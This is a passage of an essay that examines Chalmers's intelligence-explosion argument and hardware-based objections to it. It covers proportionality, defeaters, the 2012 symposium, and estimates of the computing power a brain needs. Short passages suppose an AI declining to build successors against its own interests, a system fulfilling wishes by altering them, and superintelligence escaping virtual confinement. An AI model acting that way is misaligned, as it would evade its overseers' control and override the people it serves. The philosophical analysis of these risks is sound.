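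The induction does not show how long each generation takes. To get "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so this step of his argument does depend on hardware. If each generation needed a new chip factory, the same sequence could take a very long time.

### The proportionality thesis

The induction rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. The induction also requires that people can build a system more intelligent than themselves. If designers with an intelligence of 100 can build a system of 110, that system can build one of 121, which can build one of about 133. But if the best system they could build had an intelligence of 90, and proportionality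 were exact, the best system that one could build would have an intelligence of 81.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these steps gives

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting level, with 18 of those percentage points gained in the first three generations. If each generation gains a steady 10%, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation.

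Halving the gain each time is a steep decline. The table shows the results when the first gain is 10% and later gains shrink more slowly.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Level eventually reached (start = 1) | Generations to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | never |
| 90% | 2.65 | never |
| 98% | about 130 | 144 |
| 99% | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 100% | no limit | 49 |

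A sceptic therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly, not just that they diminish. The proponent needs gains that hardly shrink over dozens of generations, since even a 10% reduction each time stops the process before intelligence has tripled. Chalmers makes the proponent's task easier by requiring the thesis to hold only for some suitable type of system and for a limited number of generations, perhaps 100.

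Chalmers's main reason to believe the thesis is that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is good evidence that greater talent produces disproportionately better results. But the thesis is about how good the products are at designing, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

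A teacher in one of Chalmers's Berkeley audiences offered a parody of the argument, which Chalmers called one of the most interesting responses he had met. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not have pupils who are 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. Defenders of the original argument can say that AI has no such fixed limit, but they then rely on a fact about AI design rather than on the form of Good's reasoning.

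In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper reports that he does not find the argument from proportionality particularly strong. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, still treats whether gains compound across generations as an open question.

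### An explosion without a single measure of intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is one quantity. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) argues that humans and machines are not on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define these levels by comparison with people and mice, but it assumes a measure of intelligence without specifying one.

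Chalmers therefore gives a version without the assumption, using two capacities he calls *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying: a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. *H* is some capacity that people care about and that rises with *G*. He suggests programming ability for *G* and a particular reasoning ability for *H*. If people can build better programmers than themselves, and those can build better ones again, programming ability explodes and the reasoning ability explodes with it.

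The formal version makes the requirements exact. Let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* that a system can give to a system it creates. *G* amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more *G* than they have, so *G*′ > *G* for people.
- In all the systems that descend from them, *G*′ rises at least in proportion to *G*.

If the first new system has δ times as much *G* as people, the *n*th can have at least δⁿ times as much. The link between *G* and *H* can be far weaker, as long as any given level of *H*, however high, comes with some sufficiently high level of *G*. For example, if *G* grows by 10% per generation and a hundredfold rise in *H* needs a thousandfold rise in *G*, that rise in *H* takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if *H* rose in proportion to *G*.

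This answers the ladder objection, because nobody has to rank humans and machines overall. It also splits the singularity into many separate questions. Chalmers finds an explosion more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he doubts that wisdom would follow as closely as calculation. A capacity could still explode indirectly. For example, better designers might be no happier themselves but better at creating happy systems, if they chose to.

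Self-amplification does not have to begin at the human level. A system far below people overall could start it if it were good enough at improving itself. Chalmers mentions this only as a possibility, since he knew of no clear example. A machine that programs very well but is poor at much else fits this description, and it might set off an intelligence explosion before anyone agreed that human-level AI had arrived.

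### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles arise if a capacity does amplify itself, but the abilities people care about do not increase with it. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, prevent anyone from using a capacity that exists.

Apart from diminishing returns, the structural obstacles are an upper limit close to human intelligence and a failure to take off, in which people cannot build anything better than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived near the maximum. Human intelligence might also be at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves although much better designs exist. He considers this unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many ways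 to improve them. Designers can also jump to a quite different design, which evolution cannot do. He offers less support for the idea that different abilities would improve together. Programming might improve without any gain in science or in settling conflicts, and he only suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting.

Defeaters can be situational, such as disasters and resource shortages, or motivational. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stall when a resource such as energy runs short. He expects foreseeable supplies of energy and money to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects AI+ to find new ones. He does not discuss the supply of chips, which later hardware objections focus on.

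He considers motivational defeaters the most likely, because he sees at least an initial case that several capacities would explode if nothing interfered. It remains uncertain whether people and machines will want to continue. As the event approaches, most people may not want to create AI+, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ might also decline to build its successors, either because people designed it that way or because it concludes that successors would be against its interests.

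A supporter of the singularity can reply that a single AI+ that strongly wants to create greater AI+ would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that system comes first, but that other AI+ systems may be able to restrain it if it comes later.

Competition makes it harder to ban AI+. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that fear of an intelligence explosion would not lead the US government to prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would stop anyone else from building AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so a more advanced rival system would probably exist by the time it was ready.

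The leaders of AI companies have since shown some of the motivation he had in mind. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI capabilities to be improved more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same later that day, according to the Foundational Questions Institute's *Could AI Become Conscious?*. A call to slow down is not yet a defeater, and even a pause of several years would not affect Chalmers's limits of decades and centuries.

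The longer the sequence of generations, the more likely a defeater is to interrupt it. If each generation had a 2% chance of being the last, a sequence of 49 would have only a 37% chance of finishing. Very short generations might lower the risk at each step, because outside events would have less time to interfere, but people would also have less time to decide to stop.

### Software, hardware and the contrast with Kurzweil

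Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040. He put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought the history of AI showed that software was the biggest bottleneck, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore considered extending hardware trends a poor way to estimate a date. He also had the impression that most neuroscientists found forecasts of whole-brain emulation, such as Kurzweil's, too optimistic.

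Kurzweil, by contrast, says he based his 2029 forecast on data on the price of computation, in remarks that the website LifeArchitect reproduces in *Ray Kurzweil*. He also says that about 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years.

Chalmers has since given hardware more credit for progress in AI. In June 2026 he spoke to Chris Hayes on the podcast episode *The AI End Game* (MS NOW, 2026; transcript published by a GitHub user in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?*, ry, 2026). He said that the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 had much the same basic design as earlier ones. The big difference was computing power, and researchers "just had to wait" until they had enough. He expected progress to continue as it had. In an earlier interview, WashU's *Q&A*, he described language models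 as the first systems that people could seriously compare with human-level intelligence.

Events have partly favoured Kurzweil on this point. Useful algorithms existed well before 2010, but researchers could not see how good they were until they had more computing power. This does not damage Chalmers's argument, which never relied on a date, but it may affect how fast the later steps go. If only software had been missing, the right program might have arrived when plenty of computers were already idle, and AI+ could have followed almost at once. If progress depends on more computing power, AI+ may be delayed until that power is available.

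Chalmers's conclusion is also weaker than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will happen and gives the year, while Chalmers claims that it will happen within centuries unless something prevents it, and thinks it quite possible that something will.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to the paper. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) traces them to a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed to invite responses from several fields. Philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and others contributed 26 commentaries. By Chalmers's rough count, four fully endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were completely sceptical. Because the contributors were invited, the count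 is not a guide to expert opinion in general.

Only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with the premises in detail: Plotnitsky, McDermott and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. Bringsjord argued that a machine limited to ordinary computation can never create one that goes beyond it, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence does not require a more powerful kind of computation. If people are ordinary computing systems, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

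McDermott raised the most central objection, that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that every step in his sequence is at least as large as δ by definition. This is correct, but it shifts the doubt to whether the sequence will always have a next member. Chalmers conceded this and said that the answer depends on proportionality.

Chalmers also argued that even if intelligence itself soon reached a limit, speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second as much as the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. The example shows how much speed alone could achieve, but that speed would take an enormous amount of hardware unless the software were more efficient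 than the brain. Five years is nearly 160 million seconds, so doing the work of even a hundred people at that rate would take the computing power of about 16 billion human minds.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He thought that people would reach superintelligence anyway, because culture develops and average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculated that three centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but not a gap nearly as large as the one between a human and a mouse.

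Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it. This complaint is a little too sweeping, since according to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander directly challenged the thesis by arguing that rising intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. In his reply, Chalmers instead addresses Aleksander's claims that human-level AI is far off and that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds.

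### Hutter on what would explode

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was one of the four firm supporters, but he doubted that people know what they mean by an explosion of intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) separates intelligence from the computing power that runs it. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world that runs on ever faster computers. If the programs and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see the programs speed up until they can't follow the activity. Eventually it might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if neither group experiences an explosion.

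Chalmers thought both the inhabitants and outsiders would probably notice something. The inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not accelerated, and new algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. Outsiders would feel the effects on their own world. For AI risk, those effects matter more than whether anyone recognises the intelligence behind them. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. In an outward explosion, people would compete for resources with something cleverer than themselves, and could probably only flee.

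Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. He and his colleague Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power, has the highest score. Intelligence therefore cannot grow without limit on this measure. For example, in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a perfect player would soon appear, and no faster computer could beat it.

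The choice of scale can create or remove an explosion. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score *I* rises steadily towards a perfect 1. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), its score is 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when *I* is 0.99, and goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1, although nothing dramatic has happened to its chess. Chalmers had already admitted that rescaling could make his argument fail.

A limit on intelligence would still leave room for a singularity if humans are far below it. But if humans already scored 0.5 on Hutter's scale, no successor could even double their score, let alone multiply it by 100. Chalmers doubts that humans are that close to the limit, but says he cannot rule it out.

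He agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. He takes a stronger position on hardware, finding an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual world with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this and expects computing power to keep growing. If he is right, anything that halts the growth of hardware would also halt the explosion.

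### Constraining an AI's values

Chalmers takes no position on whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thinks the outcome would depend largely on what the most powerful systems value. A system that valued scientific progress and was merely indifferent to human existence would probably not leave room for humans in the long run.

Chalmers would prefer the first AI+ to come from emulated or enhanced human brains, since these would start with roughly human values, including the flaws. For other systems, a programmer might write the values in directly. With machine learning or artificial evolution, people can only reward or select the behaviour they want, which gives them less control. Choosing the values is also difficult, since a machine designed to fulfil human wishes might do so by changing the wishes. Good values in one generation may not survive to the last, especially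 if a crisis forces a system to build a powerful successor quickly.

Chalmers suggests giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people have time to study each generation before they allow the next. He also recommends keeping early systems in a virtual world with no access to ours and as little information about us as possible. Like Vinge, he doubts that confinement could hold a superintelligence, so he expects the virtual world to help only at first.

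The need to instil values in machines depends partly on whether more intelligent minds would also be more moral, the possibility that Danaher described. Chalmers connects this possibility with a dispute between David Hume, who held that reason does not determine values, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality, superintelligent machines would presumably be benign, but they might also reject the values their makers gave them. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain.

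## The first hardware objection: how much computing a human mind takes

Chalmers's brain-emulation premise puts no limit on the size of the computer. If matching one human mind takes more computing power than anyone can build this century, human-level AI could be possible in principle but arrive far too late for an early intelligence explosion. Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made this objection most fully in his 2015 essay *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He estimated that reproducing a human brain's processing takes at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, nearly two million times what the leading supercomputer of the day achieved in practical work, and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

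### Dettmers's count

Neurons receive signals from one another at junctions called synapses. Most synapses lie on dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. When enough charge builds up in the cell body, the neuron usually fires and sends a pulse to other neurons. Earlier estimates of the brain's computing power, including Kurzweil's, multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate.

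Dettmers thought this missed most of the work, because dendrites do more than carry signals. A branch can produce a spike of its own, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches, and research from 2013 had shown that these spikes matter for processing information. He therefore compared a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that developers use to recognise images. He then estimated how many operations it would take to run the whole brain this way:

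8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | steps of the simulation per second |
| 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 | synapses on a typical neuron, at each of five recent steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 = 1,250 | five branches on each of 50 dendrites, at each of five recent steps |

The estimate includes five recent steps because a neuron's response depends on signals that arrived a little earlier. Dettmers took the number from human vision. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is between 2.4 and 6 frames of ordinary video. But five video frames last about 170 milliseconds, while five steps at 200 a second last only 25, so the product combines two different step lengths. The total would be about seven times smaller with 30 steps a second throughout, and more than 40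 times larger with 200 steps a second and a full 170 milliseconds of history.

Neurons also vary much more than the "typical neuron" suggests. Dettmers gives separate figures for Purkinje cells, the most complex neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which each have about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. By the same multiplication, the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells need about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about half of his total, although only about one neuron in 900 is a Purkinje cell. Dettmers accepts that, on his model, the cerebellum does almost all of the computation, although the cerebrum carries out almost all of the important functions.

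He called his total a lower bound. It leaves out learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns. It also leaves out the proteins and genes that change how a neuron behaves, and the glial cells that surround neurons.

### From the count to a date

Dettmers then asked when a supercomputer would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s, his figure for the brain. The usual ranking of supercomputers uses the LINPACK benchmark, which he considered misleading because it hardly tests how fast a machine moves data. He instead used a harder benchmark, HPCG, on which the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Getting from that speed to 10²¹ FLOP/s takes about 21 doublings.

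| Time per doubling | Year of brain-level computing |
|---|---|
| about one year | 2037 |
| 1.8 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | 2078 |

Dettmers attributed the first date to Moore's law, but a doubling every two years would give 2057. He preferred the last date. Training a large neural network means spreading the work over many processors, which must constantly exchange results. The speed of the connections between them was doubling only about every three years, and past a certain point, adding machines slows training. Memory was also a problem, since computers already spent more time moving data to the processor than calculating with it. Tianhe-2's electricity also cost about $23 million a year. Because deep learning needs even more communication than the HPCG tests, and because his figure for the brain was a minimum, Dettmers thought a date beyond 2100 might not be far wrong. In a 2025 essay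 he extended the argument to the limits of the chips themselves.

This forecast has held up fairly well on his own benchmark. The leading machine in 2025, El Capitan in California, reached 17.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on HPCG, 30 times Tianhe-2's speed. Speed has therefore doubled about every two years, and at that pace a supercomputer would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s in the late 2050s. The 10²¹ figure is the weaker part of the argument.

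### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's lower figures

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for one that captures the important details of every neuron and connection. By his 2024 book, he had lowered his main estimate to 10¹⁴.

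Kurzweil did not think the exact number mattered much, because an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. But the length of the delay depends on how fast computing improves. His 2001 figure is about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's, a difference of nearly 16 doublings, which would take about 16 years at one doubling a year and about 47 years at one every three years.

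The most careful study of the question is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms
- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose function machines can already approximate
- calculating the most that the brain's energy supply would allow
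- measuring how much information the brain moves around

Most of the resulting estimates fall between about 10¹² and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible on the first method, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that his way of choosing experts may have favoured low numbers.

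The energy method gives particular reason to doubt Dettmers's figure. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg used this principle and the brain's power supply of about 20 watts to calculate that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Dettmers's total is only 19 times lower. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. If that holds for the brain's processing in general, the brain performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ such operations per second. A computer could still need 10²¹ operations per second to imitate the brain, but only because the imitation would take far more operations than the brain itself uses.

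Dettmers considered communication the main bottleneck, but comparing brains and computers on communication gives a less discouraging result than he expected. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measures how many connections in a large network a system can follow per second. On this measure, the brain was between about equal to Sequoia, the best supercomputer of the time, and 30 times better, whereas Dettmers's gap was a factor of nearly two million. AI Impacts calls its figure hazy because it rests on many assumptions.

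### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, answered Dettmers's calculation in 2021. He accepted the number of neurons and, roughly, the number of steps and synapses, but he objected mainly to multiplying them together.

Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches assumes a separate calculation for every pair, although in most pairs the synapse is not on that branch. Byrnes argued that a computer could add up the signals within each branch and pass on only the total. The amount of computation would then depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches.

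He also saw no need to revisit five earlier steps for the synapses and five more for the branches. A simulation can keep a few numbers for the neuron's present state, such as its voltage, and update them at each step. Those numbers already include the effects of earlier signals. Finally, most synapses have received no signal for the past few hundred milliseconds, so the computer can skip them.

| Change | Dettmers | Byrnes | Reduction |
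|---|---|---|---|
| Add synapses and branches | 10,000 × 250 | 10,000 + 250 | 244-fold |
| Keep a running state | 5 × 5 | about 1 | 25-fold |
| Skip silent synapses | all active | about a tenth active | 10-fold |

Together these changes cut the total about 61,000-fold, and Byrnes gave a rounded figure of 50,000. He asked readers not to treat the reduced number as his estimate of the computing a brain simulation needs, since he was only showing that Dettmers's number was unsupported. A cut of that size would still remove nearly 16 of the 21 doublings in the forecast and move Dettmers's date from 2078 to about 2031.

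In a December 2025 note, Byrnes wrote that he no longer endorsed many details in the opening of his reply, which he had written when he was new to neuroscience. But he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the calculation.

That criticism does not address the processes that Dettmers omitted, such as changes in proteins and genes. Byrnes replied that a complicated mechanism may do a simple job. Neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the brain's circuits for producing regular rhythms, but a programmer can write a sine function in one line. He also argued that people can learn rocket engineering, which their ancestors never did, so the brain's way of learning must be fairly general. He doubted that an impossibly intricate mechanism could be so general, though he called this an intuition and not a rigorous argument.

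Other research supports Dettmers's view that a single neuron does a lot of computing. A team trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of one simulated cortical neuron. According to the article quoted in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, the networks needed five to eight layers, and usually about 1,000 artificial neurons, to reach 99% accuracy at the scale of milliseconds. The post points out that biological neurons might need a similar overhead to imitate artificial ones. Two very different devices can each be bad at copying the other, so the difficulty of copying a biological neuron is weak evidence that it does more useful work than an artificial one.

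Neuroscience can't yet settle the matter. Carlsmith gives the example of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. In another case, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microchip that they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

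Because so little is known, experts' estimates depend heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some, like Byrnes, start with a simple model of the neuron and add detail only when there is evidence that it matters. Others, like Dettmers, start with all the biology and want evidence before they leave anything out.

### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

Even an exact estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the brain would not establish the minimum that intelligence requires. If a computer with 10²¹ FLOP/s could fully simulate a brain, that much would be enough, but another program might do the same work with far less. To rule out a singularity, Dettmers needs a lower bound for any intelligent system, but his calculation concerns only one design.

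Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel and know that this many is enough, but couldn't tell from the steel bridge how few bricks a better design could use.

Byrnes developed the point in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) with the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly or, vastly more slowly, by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly on a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had already run the games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with some patches for particular games.

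By this reasoning, Byrnes thought 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would probably be more than enough to run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of January 2023 could do it at human speed. He assumed somebody had already found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient, so this is not a forecast of what the first human-level AI will need. The figure is also partly guesswork. He reduced it by a factor of perhaps 100 to account for the difference between simulating neurons and running the brain's methods directly, and said he did so without justification.

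The cerebellum shows how much this difference could matter. In Dettmers's model, it accounts for nearly all of the brain's computation. Byrnes regards it as a massive workaround for slow signals between neurons. If Byrnes is right, an AI on fast chips could do without most of it.

Dettmers anticipated the reply that better algorithms would need less computing, and called it arrogant. The brain uses a great deal of energy, and food limits how many neurons an animal can support, so for hundreds of millions of years natural selection has strongly favored getting as much as possible out of each neuron. He thought it naive to expect people to beat a design they do not yet understand. He also objected that the claim that a better algorithm exists has little practical value because nobody can disprove it.

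The argument from evolution has some force. Byrnes himself thinks the brain's general design is good, and expects that leaving out functions such as smell would reduce the computing needed by perhaps half. But evolution had to build with slow, living cells, and it selected for survival, not for programming or mathematics. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. He thought it conceivable that a mind the size of a crow's, designed for science, could outperform people at science too.

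The complaint about falsifiability also applies to Dettmers. His conclusion requires that no algorithm could do the same work with less computing. Nobody can establish this by searching, although a single working program could refute it. Christiano offered the sceptic better support when he told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to the most efficient possible and to use most of the brain's resources. An estimate of the brain's computing power would then also be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

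### Computers and AI models in 2026

The largest AI data centres of 2026 have roughly half a million chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This reaches Dettmers's number about half a century before his preferred date, but he would reject the count because it uses the chips' theoretical peak on simple, low-precision arithmetic and ignores delays in moving data. The data centres do show that money can partly make up for slow progress in hardware. Dettmers projected the growth of the fastest single supercomputer, whereas AI developers bought chips in enormous numbers and chose methods suited to those chips.

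The estimates have very different consequences for an intelligence explosion. The table shows how many human minds a computer performing 10²¹ FLOP/s could run at normal speed if arithmetic were the only limit.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10¹⁴ | 10 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 50,000 |
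| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| Dettmers | 1.075 × 10²¹ | just under 1 |

If the world's largest data centre could run only one human-level mind, that mind would add little to AI research, but a million minds running there could form a larger research community than any company has. Real machines would run fewer minds than their computing power alone suggests because, as Carlsmith warns, they also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

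AI models already do much of what once seemed to require a human mind, without copying the brain's cells. In 2020 Carlsmith gave examples of tasks that a brain can perform, such as writing code within an hour to solve a difficult software problem from a description, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI systems can now do both kinds of work. Fifty of the chips described above, enough to run a large language model, have a combined peak of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a ten-thousandth of Dettmers's figure.

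In 2015 Dettmers responded to evidence of this kind by denying that programs saw as well as people do, even though they could already beat people at naming the objects in photographs. Someone who can't name an unfamiliar plant can still judge how it grows and how it would feel to touch. A sceptic can make the same point about today's models, and the full range of human abilities might need much more computing than these models use. But on Chalmers's argument about self-amplifying capacities, an intelligence explosion does not need the full range.

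All of these figures are for running a mind, and creating one takes much more computing. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train. A person's learning requires no computation beyond running the brain. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 years of human life come to about 10²⁴ operations, which a computer with 10²¹ FLOP/s could perform in 16 minutes. If the brain runs at Dettmers's rate, the same computer would need 32 years. But nobody knows how to train an AI as efficiently as a child learns. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times higher when extrapolated from language models than when estimated from the brain.

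## The second hardware objection: whether chips are near their limits

Dettmers's 2015 essay was about how much computing a mind needs. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he turned to the supply of computing power, arguing that AI chips had almost stopped improving and that more computing power could keep making models better for only one or perhaps two more years. If he is right, AI systems that design their successors will have no better hardware to run them on.

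The title covers more than hardware. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. His case about chips does not depend on that definition. (He dictated the essay, and an AI model produced more than 95% of the final text.)

### Why memory holds chips back

A computer has to move numbers to one place before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make combining numbers much more efficient, but they help less with moving them, because signals still have to cross the chip. Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small memory where a processor keeps data it will soon need again. Processors have several levels of cache that all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because more of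 their storage is far from the circuits that do the arithmetic.

The gap is even wider for data outside the processor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical figures of about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one 16-bit operation and about 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from main memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as doing one operation with it.

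Chips get around this by using each number many times after reading it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations on two million numbers, and each number takes part in a thousand multiplications. Writing a reply to a single user is much less efficient, because for each new word a language model's chips must read from memory nearly all the numbers they use, and they use each one about once. Companies therefore serve many users at the same time, so that the chips can read each number once and use it for all of them.

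Slides from January 2026 by Stanford computer architect John Hennessy show how the need to reuse data has grown in Google's AI chips. The last column below is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory.

| Google chip | Peak 16-bit speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations needed per byte to keep the chip busy |
|---|---|---|---|
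| TPU v2 | 46 | 600 | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 224 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | 312 |

Nvidia's chips follow the same pattern. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI) released between 2007 and 2025. In the best GPU of each year, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 69% a year and memory bandwidth by 30%. Over ten years, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 190 and bandwidth by about 14. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues warn of a "memory wall" that would keep GPUs from reaching their full speed.

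Dettmers concludes that manufacturers could easily build a chip with very high arithmetic speed, but nobody could supply it with data fast enough to use that speed. He exaggerates when he says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area and arithmetic a trivial part. Hennessy puts memory at 44% of the area and arithmetic at 39% on the TPU v2, an older design. Dettmers's main point still holds, because programs will speed up by less than arithmetic does.

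### Gains that work only once

According to Dettmers, GPU performance relative to cost peaked around 2018. He attributes later progress to features that designers can add only once, such as Tensor Cores (circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, memory chips stacked close to the processor). He also includes the reductions in numerical precision to 16, 8 and then 4 bits per number.

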